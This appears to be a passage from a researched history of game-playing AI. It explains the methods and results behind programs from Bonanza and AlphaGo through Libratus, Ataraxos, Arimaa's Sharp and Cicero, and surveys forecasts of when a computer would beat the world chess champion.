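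Shogi, or Japanese chess, shows how much a better evaluation function can achieve by itself. It has a larger board than chess, and captured pieces can return to play on the capturer's side. Igami says that shogi programs had reached amateur level at best before Bonanza, which the chemist Kunihito Hoki began writing in 2005. Bonanza's evaluation function had 50 million adjustable numbers, mostly for combinations of three pieces. Nobody could set so many by hand, so Hoki fitted them to 50,000 games between professionals. Bonanza and a successor, Ponanza, still looked ahead by minimax. Bonanza won the computer championship in 2006, and Ponanza beat the holder of one of the two most prestigious human titles in 2017.

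Go programs lacked what players called intuition. A strong player can often see at a glance who is ahead and which few moves are worth considering, without being able to state a rule for either judgement. Chess masters do this too, but chess programmers could manage without it because counting pieces was a fair substitute. Plaat suggests that people did not understand how they judged Go positions well enough to turn it into an efficient algorithm.

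A *Wired* article quoted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014) describes work by the cognitive scientist Michael Harré, who tested how well the stones around a move predicted what players of different strengths would do. Players became more predictable as they got stronger, until near-professional level, where the trend reversed. Harré's best guess was that players at that level were also responding to the rest of the board. If so, no list of local patterns could fully describe what professionals take into account.

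### Monte Carlo tree search

A game of Go is hard to score until it is finished. Monte Carlo programs therefore play a position out to the end many times with random moves and count how often each side wins. In 1993, the physicist Brügmann wrote such a program for the 9×9 board. It played better than random play but worse than programs with hand-written Go knowledge, and Plaat recalls that most researchers considered it a curiosity.

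Purely random games have an obvious flaw. Suppose that a move loses to one reply and wins against the other 199. Random games will make it look almost certain to win, but any competent opponent will find the reply. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, dealt with this by combining random games with a growing tree of positions. The method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and it repeats four steps:

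1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the stored tree.
2. On reaching its edge, add a new position.
3. Play a random game from there to the end.
4. Update the number of visits and wins for every position along the path.

After thousands of repetitions, the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

The important choice is which move to follow. The best-known rule, UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

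w/v + C × √(ln N / v)

where v is the number of visits to the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and C is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose that C is 1 and the program has played 100 games from a position. Move A has won 42 of 70 and move B 15 of 30. Their values are 0.60 + 0.26 = 0.86 and 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89, so the program tries B next, although A has the better record. If B keeps winning half its games, A's value will be higher again after about seven more.

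The same rule chooses the opponent's replies. In the example with 200 replies, the one that refutes the move soon has the best record, so the program visits it more and more often, and the move's winning rate falls. With enough repetitions, the averages approach the minimax value. The tree also grows unevenly, deepest where the moves look best. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) lists this as one of the method's two advantages over minimax, along with needing no evaluation function.

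Go programs improved quickly. GNU Go, which used the older methods, held a rank of 5 kyu on a public server, five grades below the lowest dan grade. By 2015, Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan there. In a tournament Silver and colleagues ran between programs, Crazy Stone rated about 1,500 Elo points above GNU Go. Part of that gain came from better playouts, the games a program plays from a position to the end. The leading programs had replaced purely random moves with moves that fitted patterns from expert games. But in 2014 even these programs still needed about four handicap stones against a professional.

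Monte Carlo tree search did not do as well in chess as in Go. *Neural Networks for Chess* says that alpha-beta search is usually faster and more accurate when both methods work. A single capture can decide a chess position, and sampling can easily miss a capture that an exhaustive search will find.

### AlphaGo's two networks

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network suggests moves, so the program has fewer to consider, and the value network estimates who will win, so the program doesn't have to look as far ahead. Both take the board as a 19×19 image, with extra layers of information such as how many empty points each group of stones touches.

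DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from a public server. In games it had not seen, the network predicted the player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier work, and took three milliseconds to do so. A copy of this network then improved through self-play until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Much of what players called intuition could evidently be learned from examples.

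The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind used every position from the human games, the network memorised the results of those games, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games by self-play and took one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strongest policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

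During a game, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, and u is a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. An untried move with a probability of 40% therefore gets 40 times the bonus of one with 1%, and the bonus halves after the first visit. When AlphaGo reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. Silver and colleagues found that the policy network trained on human moves worked better in this search than its stronger copy. They think this is because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, while the copy concentrates on one.

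Silver and colleagues tested how much each part contributed by running a tournament between versions with parts removed, with five seconds per move on a single machine. Versions without the policy network used a simpler move predictor instead.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
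| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, no look-ahead | 1517 |
| Playouts only | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs, had a rating of 1,929 on the same scale. Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, more than any other single change, so reducing the number of moves it considered was clearly important. But the value network and the playouts both evaluate positions, so each can partly make up for the loss of the other. With both removed, AlphaGo could not evaluate positions or look ahead, and its rating fell by 1,373 points.

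In October 2015 a larger version of AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its match against Kasparov. Others besides DeepMind also tried neural networks. Brundage writes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its author had added neural networks.

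### Learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, showed that a program could learn Go without human experience. AlphaGo's networks began with human moves, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. It used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, without playouts.

AlphaGo Zero could improve without a teacher because look-ahead usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself. The program plays against itself, using tree search to choose each move. The network then learns to predict both the moves that the search preferred and the winner of the game. The next round of searches starts from a better network and finds still better moves. In each step, training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce this quantity:

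(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. π is the set of move probabilities produced by the search, and p is the set produced by the network alone. The last term keeps the network's weights small, which makes it less likely to memorise particular games.

After training for three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero did not always learn things in the same order as humans. It took a long time to learn ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn almost at once.

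Much of the improvement came from the design of the network. A newer type, with shortcuts between its layers, added more than 600 Elo points in a comparison on the same training games. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Search still added more than 2,000 points to a larger version trained for 40 days, which was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The rating without search was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

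In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, training a separate copy of their program, AlphaZero, for each game. In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta program, at a minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. This 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The result cast doubt on the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess.

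### What "hard for computers" meant

Before 2006, calling Go hard for computers mostly meant that it was hard for alpha-beta search. AlphaZero's results support this view, because the gap between chess and Go looked much smaller with a different method. Using the same settings for both games, AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight. The opponents were different, so these times do not show which game is harder, but they also do not suggest that Go needed a different kind of intelligence.

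Draughts suits this kind of search. It has few legal moves, partly because captures are compulsory, and counting pieces is a useful guide to who is ahead. Programs reached the champion's level in draughts before they did in chess, and researchers have since proved that perfect play leads to a draw. *On AO\*, Proof Number Search and Minimax Search* (2021) finds that alpha-beta search with a reliable evaluation function beat top players at draughts, chess and Othello. It failed at Go and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board), which have many legal moves and positions that are hard to evaluate.

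A game can also be hard for machines because computers are too slow. Chess suited alpha-beta search from the start, but no machine beat the world champion in a match until forty years after Simon's forecast. Programmers had most of the right method long before they had computers fast enough to make it work.

The claim that a game was hard only for the old method is easy to make after a machine has won, and more useful if it lets people rank games in advance. People could do this for alpha-beta search by counting the legal moves and checking whether a simple score predicted the winner. Both checks ranked draughts as easier than chess, and chess as easier than Go. But neither could show when somebody would find a better method, or whether a new one was promising. In 2007, a year after Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, Deep Blue's chief engineer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, still preferred alpha-beta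 search for Go. According to the article quoted in *The Mystery of Go*, he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role in beating the best human players. Nine years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol using Monte Carlo tree search.

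## Hidden information, video games and games designed to be hard for computers

In poker and Stratego, unlike chess and Go, the value of a move depends on what the opponent infers from it. Programs overcame this problem in two-player poker by 2017, but not in Stratego until 2025. Video games added other obstacles, such as rare rewards and enormous numbers of possible actions. The inventor of the board game Arimaa designed it to be hard for computers.

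### A bluffing game with three cards

In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a tiny version of poker that shows where ordinary look-ahead fails. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 passes or bets another chip. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 either folds and loses one chip, or calls, and the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other. If Player 1 passes, Player 2 may pass or bet in the same way.

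Suppose that Player 2 holds the 2 and Player 1 bets. Player 1 must hold the 1 or the 3. If Player 1 always bets with the 3 and bluffs with the 1 with probability b, the average value of calling is

(2b − 2) / (1 + b)

If Player 1 never bluffs, calling is worth −2 chips and folding is worth −1, so Player 2 should fold. If Player 1 always bluffs, calling is worth 0, so Player 2 should call. The cards and bets are the same in both cases, but the position has no single score for a minimax program to use until somebody specifies how often Player 1 bluffs.

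How often Player 1 should bluff depends in turn on how often Player 2 calls. If Player 1 holds the 1, passing loses one chip. If Player 2 always calls with the 3 and calls with the 2 with probability c, a bluff is worth −½ − 3c/2 on average, which is better than −1 only if c is below one third. Any predictable choice therefore starts a cycle. If Player 1 never bluffs, Player 2 should stop calling with the 2. Player 1 should then always bluff, so Player 2 should always call, and Player 1 should stop bluffing again.

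The cycle ends if Player 1 bluffs a third of the time and Player 2 calls with the 2 a third of the time. Each player then does equally well on average with either choice. These frequencies are part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players take turns going first, even against an opponent who knows the strategy in full.

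### Learning from regret

Full-sized poker has far too many situations for anyone to work out by hand how often to choose each action. Regret minimisation finds these frequencies through self-play. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains the idea using rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar.

Suppose you play rock and your opponent plays paper, so you lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is one dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is two dollars better. Your regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching chooses the next action with probabilities proportional to the positive regrets, here 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If you then play scissors and lose to rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

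An opponent who knew the method could predict these swings and exploit them. But when both sides use it in a two-player game of this kind, their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot warn that people often mistakenly expect the final strategy to approach one.

Counterfactual regret minimisation extends the method to games with several decisions. It keeps separate totals for each information set, which consists of everything a player knows when making a decision. Kuhn's game has 12. "I hold the 2 and my opponent has bet" is one of them, although it covers two possible deals. In each round, the regret for an action increases by

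π × (value of the action − value of the current mixture)

where π is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this information set if the player did everything possible to reach it.

In Kuhn's game, both players start by choosing at random. For Player 2, calling with the 2 is then worth 0 on average and folding is worth −1, so in the next round Player 2 always calls with the 2, and also with the 3 for a similar reason. Every bluff now loses two chips, so the regrets begin to shift Player 1 towards passing with the 1. Both players' strategies keep swinging, but each strategy's average over all the rounds settles.

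### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used this approach to come very close to solving two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Their program, Cepheus, would lose less than a thousandth of the big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand on average, even to a perfect opponent.

No-limit hold'em lets players choose the size of their bets, which creates far more situations than fixed bets do. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, handled this with three parts, which Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe in *Libratus*. The first part used regret minimisation to solve a simplified game that treated similar situations alike, and the solution served as a blueprint for the whole game. The second part solved a more detailed version of the situation Libratus had reached during a hand. The third part repaired possible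 weaknesses in the blueprint between sessions, guided by how opponents had played.

A chess program can analyse the current position and ignore the rest of the game. In Kuhn's game, however, the right response to a bet depends on which cards Player 1 would have bet with, including cards that Player 1 does not hold. As Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, the second part of Libratus therefore made its solution to the smaller problem fit the strategy for the whole game, rather than solving that problem in isolation.

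In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played four leading professionals in Pittsburgh for 20 days. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it was ahead by $1,766,250 in chips after 120,000 hands, an average of nearly $15 a hand. A poker match needs this many hands because the cards strongly affect the result of each one. Brown and Sandholm found the lead statistically significant.

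Pluribus extended the approach to six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It also computed a blueprint through self-play with regret minimisation, then looked a limited distance ahead during each hand. But with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. In a three-player version of Kuhn's game, one player can shift chips between the other two without affecting their own average result, and all three strategies still form an equilibrium. A player can therefore follow an equilibrium strategy and lose because of another player's choice. The evidence for Pluribus's strength is therefore mainly its results against professionals.

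### Stratego before Ataraxos

Libratus and Pluribus had to reason about every hand an opponent could hold. This would be infeasible in Stratego, which has more than 10^33 possible set-ups. Stratego is also harder because a game often lasts hundreds of moves (DeepMind, 2022). *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that the whole game tree has about 10^535 positions.

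That paper introduced DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, which learned through self-play and did not look ahead during a game. Its main innovation was a change to the learning process that made the two sides' strategies settle near an equilibrium instead of circling around it. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website and ranked among the top three players there.

Sokota and colleagues, who later built Ataraxos, give several reasons not to count this as a victory over the best humans. Most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses that a program might repeat. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues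 had an interest in making DeepNash look weak, but the championship results support their argument. They asked DeepMind for a match between DeepNash and Ataraxos, and DeepMind replied that the code for DeepNash no longer worked.

### How Ataraxos plays

Ataraxos has one network that arranges its 40 pieces and another that chooses moves. Both started without human games and learned from 163 million games of self-play. After each batch of games, training raised the probability of the decisions that had led to wins.

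In bluffing games, this procedure tends to cycle between strategies, as it would in Kuhn's game. Sokota and colleagues dampened the cycles with a penalty for moving away from random play. Both the penalty and the changes to the networks started large and shrank during training. The program stayed weak if the penalty shrank too slowly, but if it shrank too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, then became predictable and stopped learning.

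A third network, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. It was trained on the finished program's own games, with the identity of every piece recorded. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so that together they form a complete and plausible arrangement.

When Ataraxos has to move, it combines the networks as follows:

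1. The belief network generates a sample of possible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 plies, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of who is winning in the positions it reaches.
4. It raises the probability of moves with good averages, but penalises large departures from the move network's original probabilities.
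5. It picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

With 1,000 continuations, this takes about 1.3 seconds per move. Sokota and colleagues changed parts of the search and found that step 4 was essential.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete search | 2218 |
| Hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent moved at random | 2148 |
| Move network only, no look-ahead | 2095 |
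| Search without the penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

Without the penalty, looking ahead made the program about 360 points weaker. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search used the move network as a stand-in for the opponent and exploited that network's peculiarities, using tricks that failed against anyone else. The complete search added only about 120 points, whereas search added more than 2,000 to AlphaGo Zero. Rating differences are generally small in Stratego, but most of Ataraxos's strength still came from its training.

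Ataraxos went on to beat Niemeijer by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Players noticed that its pieces were unusually hard to identify from their movements, and that it put valuable pieces near the front more often than people do. According to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the developers of Ataraxos, told MIT News that a person may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, whereas the program does not overreact and give its secrets away.

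The same methods worked in Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The move network alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, though it beat Niemeijer only narrowly, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With look-ahead added, the program beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent.

Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, and DeepNash used over 30 times as many games. Part of the saving came from a fast simulator, which could update the board about 10 million times a second. But DeepMind had already used far more computing power to train a weaker program, so the main thing missing in Stratego was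 a better method, as in Go more than in chess.

### Arimaa, a game made to favour people

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He wanted a game that people could learn easily and play with an ordinary chess set, but that would be hard for programs built like Deep Blue. He published the rules in 2002.

Each player has an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, in descending order of strength, and arranges them freely on the first two rows. On each turn, a player takes up to four steps, which can be split among several pieces. A piece steps to a neighbouring square, though rabbits cannot step backwards. A piece can push or pull weaker enemy pieces, and it freezes any weaker enemy piece next to it unless that piece has a friendly piece beside it. Four squares are traps, where a piece disappears if no friendly piece is beside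 it. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

These rules made the usual methods of chess programs less effective. The four steps combine into about 17,000 possible moves per turn. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, a program that examined a billion positions could search only about four turns ahead, compared with nearly 12 in chess. Each side has almost 65 million possible starting arrangements, so programmers could not prepare a useful book of openings. Captures are rare, so counting pieces is a poor guide for much of the game. Wu, in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (2015), adds that the large number of moves is a problem for people too. But the board changes slowly, so people can plan ahead and reuse their judgements about parts of it.

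Syed offered $10,000 to anyone whose program could win before 2020. According to the Arimaa website, he reasoned that if computers kept improving at the same rate, look-ahead alone would not beat the best human until at least that year, but that advances in AI could bring the date forward considerably. The formal terms, also on the website, required the program to beat three selected players over at least three games each, on an ordinary computer.

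People won 82 of the 97 games in the first eleven annual contests, and some of their losses came in games where they had given the program a handicap. They won 7 to 2 in 2014. In April 2015 David Wu's program Sharp won 7 to 2 and took the prize, which had grown to $12,000. Wu, who later wrote the Go program KataGo, had expected to do well but not to win so decisively. He told the engineering school at Harvard, his old university, that one of that year's experiments had happened to bring a huge improvement.

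Sharp was an alpha-beta program of the kind Syed had designed the game to defeat. Several people had tried Monte Carlo tree search in Arimaa without much success. Wu instead used records of expert games to learn which moves tended to be good, so that Sharp could search the others less deeply. He also improved its evaluation function by hand. Teaching Sharp to place each piece near the enemy pieces it could most efficiently dominate added nearly 80 Elo points. On the Arimaa site, Sharp's rating at tournament speed rose by about 190 points between 2011 and 2014, then by 315 in the next year, far more than the earlier trend would have predicted.

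A win by 7 to 2 is not strong evidence of superiority, since an equal player would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Wu wrote that there was still "a small way to go" before a program would clearly dominate the best people. Sharp had met the formal terms of the prize nearly five years early. But the Arimaa website elsewhere described the prize as being for a program "considerably better" than the top players, and Sharp had not yet shown that it was.

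Arimaa's defeat suggests that a designer can make a game hard for existing programs, but not for future ones. Syed correctly identified the weaknesses of chess programs in 2002, and the rules kept programs from winning for over a decade. He hoped that the prize would lead to radically new approaches, but the rules didn't require any. Sharp won by using better pruning to deal with the large number of moves, much as chess programmers had done.

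The time computers took to beat the best human players at Arimaa is also hard to interpret because so few people were involved. Most of the programs had a single author, and the human players had been studying the game for little more than ten years. After AlphaZero, Syed offered another $10,000 for a program that learned Arimaa purely through self-play and could beat Sharp in a ten-game match. Apparently nobody has claimed it, perhaps because nobody with enough computing power has tried.

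A game can also be hard for modern methods but easy for older ones. Queen Mary University of London reported in March 2026 that learning from patterns is not enough to master Nim, even though a short calculation finds the perfect move.

### What made video games hard

Most Atari games have only one player and involve no bluffing. The main problem for a program is finding out which actions earn points. It usually begins by pressing buttons at random and learns to repeat whatever raised its score. This works in games that award points every few seconds, but in Montezuma's Revenge the character must climb ladders, cross a gap by rope and avoid a rolling skull before picking up a key, which earns the first points. An Atari controller allows 18 different actions, so random play would produce a particular sequence of ten actions about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The DeepMind program that learned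 dozens of Atari games in 2015 scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

Researchers made progress by changing how programs explore. Some methods gave the program an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Another, Go-Explore, stored places the program had reached and returned to them before exploring further. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the games tester's score in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

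A long game creates a related difficulty, because a reward may come thousands of actions after the decision that earned it. Learning programs usually multiply a future reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay, so a reward n steps away counts as

γ^n

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.004% of its value, so it has almost no effect on the program's choices. Raising γ to 0.9997 preserves 74% of the value, but the program then has to work out which of the thousand actions led to the reward. A game of Dota 2 involved about 20,000 decisions for each of OpenAI's programs, compared with about 40 moves per player in a typical game of chess.

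StarCraft II is a long game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. Each action combines a command, a group of units and often a target location. DeepMind estimated that this gives about 10^26 possible actions at each step, too many for a program to list and compare. Its program AlphaStar therefore chose the parts of an action one after another. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, because random play would almost never produce a working army.

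StarCraft II strategies also tend to beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. A program that trains only against its latest version can learn to beat that version and forget how to beat older ones. DeepMind trained AlphaStar against a league of earlier versions and opponents that specialised in finding weaknesses. AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked players under the restricted conditions of the 2019 league games, according to Smithsonian Magazine. This result did not establish whether it could beat the very best players.

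NetHack, a single-player dungeon game from 1987, has nearly all of these difficulties except a human opponent. It generates a new dungeon for every game, so memorising a route doesn't help. Players choose among dozens of commands, may need tens of thousands of turns to finish, and must start again if their character dies. In a 2021 competition, no program came close to finishing the game, and the best hand-written programs beat those that had learned to play.

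The clearest recent win in a video game with hidden information is the Generals.io program's victory over Mithraaaa. As in StarCraft II, players fight over a map they can only partly see, but Generals.io is much simpler and its simulator runs quickly. So even after AlphaStar and Ataraxos, the evidence for superhuman play is stronger in small games that can be simulated quickly than in large commercial ones.

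### Bridge and Diplomacy

Self-play is less reliable when players have to cooperate, because a good strategy for one partner depends on the conventions of the other. Neller and Lanctot give an example in which two people choose separately between a film and a football match. Each prefers a different event, but both get nothing unless they choose the same one. Meeting at the film and meeting at the match are both equilibria, but if one person follows the first and the other follows the second, they end up apart.

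Sokota and colleagues also applied their methods to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. In two-player games, their program, Ataraxos, averaged 24.65 points out of 25 and achieved a perfect score 78% of the time. But its partner was always another copy of Ataraxos, which used and interpreted hints in the same way, so the result is little evidence of how well it would play with an unfamiliar partner.

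Bidding in bridge raises the same issue, except that opponents also hear the calls. The rules entitle them to know what the partners have agreed each call means. A program therefore needs a bidding system it can explain, and it must also interpret its opponents' systems. The 2022 contest that NooK won avoided these problems by leaving out the bidding. In October 2026, Clubic still listed bridge among the games that machines had not fully mastered.

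Diplomacy adds negotiation in ordinary language. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They talk in private, make promises they are free to break, and then reveal their moves at the same time. A player usually needs allies to win, so a program has to make proposals that people understand and want to accept. A program trained only by playing against itself can develop conventions that make no sense to human partners. Researchers at Meta reduced this problem by penalising their programs for straying too far from human play.

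Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, combined such a planner with a language model that read and wrote messages. It finished in the top 10% of players in an online league. According to Clubic, Meta presented this as human-level play and did not claim that Cicero was better than the best specialists.

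## Forecasts of the chess milestone, 1957 to 1997

From 1957 until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, people predicted in lectures, bets, panel discussions and surveys when a machine would beat the best human chess players. By the 1980s the predictions ranged from "in five years" to "never", and many put the milestone later than it actually came.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He was speaking at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and had written the talk with Allen Newell. The society's journal printed it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer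 would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

The talk contained very little evidence about chess, as the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of the relevant kind. His examples included a program that found proofs of theorems and one that learned to tell two letters apart. One computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. He based his ten-year forecast on these examples and the pace of research.

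Hans Berliner, a chess master who later built the program Hitech, remembered laughing at the forecast. He had read about the chess program Newell and Simon were developing with Cliff Shaw, and saw nothing in it that resembled master play. In a recollection reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he pointed out that the program had never played a tournament game and had shown serious weaknesses even in casual games.

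Simon never withdrew the forecast. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, asked him where it had appeared (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon replied that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. He did not explain why a ten-year forecast that took forty years to come true counted as a success, though according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* he acknowledged being off by a factor of four. Berliner recalled that Simon usually defended such predictions as a way to motivate the field to pursue important goals. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and a friend of Simon's, had also asked him about the missed dates. In *Herbert Simon*, from *This Could Be Important*, she calls his explanation not entirely convincing.

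The defence works better for the list of predictions than for their dates. Computers eventually did what Simon predicted in chess, and they made progress on his prediction about a theorem. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) suggested that the closest match to the theorem prediction was a program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture since the 1930s, although a human had posed the problem. Both results took about four times as long as Simon had allowed, so his dates were useless for planning, even if they encouraged researchers.

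### Levy's bets

The next famous forecast came in August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh during a workshop on AI. David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who was earning £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that it would not. He had easily beaten one of the better programs of the decade a few weeks earlier, and he thought McCarthy underestimated how complex chess was.

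Sources disagree about who took the bet. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy says that McCarthy and the host, Donald Michie, each took half. A set of lecture slides, *Chess and Informatics*, names McCarthy and Newell instead. Levy's version is more reliable, since he repeated it for decades and collected the money. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he said that two more people joined later for £250 each: Seymour Papert of MIT, who first offered to bet on five years instead of ten, and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki. Michie then doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250. In a letter of February 1979, reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, Levy reported that everyone had paid promptly except Kozdrowicki, who had not paid.

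Levy saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In 1978 he played the best one, CHESS 4.7, in Toronto and won by 3½ to 1½. *Chess and Informatics* gives the score as 4½ to 1½, but Levy recalled that they never played the sixth game. He had noticed that programs calculated everything a few moves ahead and nothing beyond that, so he made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. In the fourth game, when he was well ahead in the match, he tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen, and he lost badly.

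McCarthy told Levy that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, but all the progress had come from programs that simply examined enormous numbers of positions. Levy won a second, five-year bet of $1,000 by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He did not make a third bet but offered a prize to the first team whose program could beat him. In December 1989 Deep Thought beat him by four games to none, the score Levy had predicted.

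Levy's opinion had changed long before that. In about 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". By August 1977, a year before the bet ended, he was telling Sports Illustrated that he would need odds the next time (*Let's go, big beige machine!*, 1977). In a 1979 interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said that a computer would certainly become champion eventually, because computers would be perhaps a hundred thousand or a million times faster within a decade.

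Levy was right that speed would be enough to beat the champion, but that figure was far too high for chess. *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a newspaper column by Rocks from February 1989, put the best programs of the late 1970s at about 4,000 positions per second and Deep Thought at 700,000, so chess programs had become less than 200 times faster in about ten years. Even Deep Blue, which reached 200 million positions per second in 1997, was only 50,000 times faster than the programs Levy had faced in the 1970s.

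### Five years, twenty years or never

By the early 1980s, the people who built chess programs disagreed widely about when a computer might become world champion. When participants discussed the question on the last evening of one computer chess championship, Monroe Newborn, who had written the program Ostrich, said it could happen within five years. Others said ten or fifteen years, and Ken Thompson, who co-designed the chess machine Belle, said more than twenty. A few said it would never happen. The most common answer was by 2000 or shortly afterwards.

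Thompson was cautious because Belle and Cray Blitz were barely masters, and he suspected that look-ahead had stopped producing much improvement. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), an internet post from that November, reports Thompson's estimate as 25 to 30 years, or 2006 to 2011. The post itself allows up to 40 years, and predicts that the champion program will need a database of tens or hundreds of thousands of chess patterns. In fact, look-ahead continued to produce improvement. Belle's rating passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought was more than 300 points stronger by 1990.

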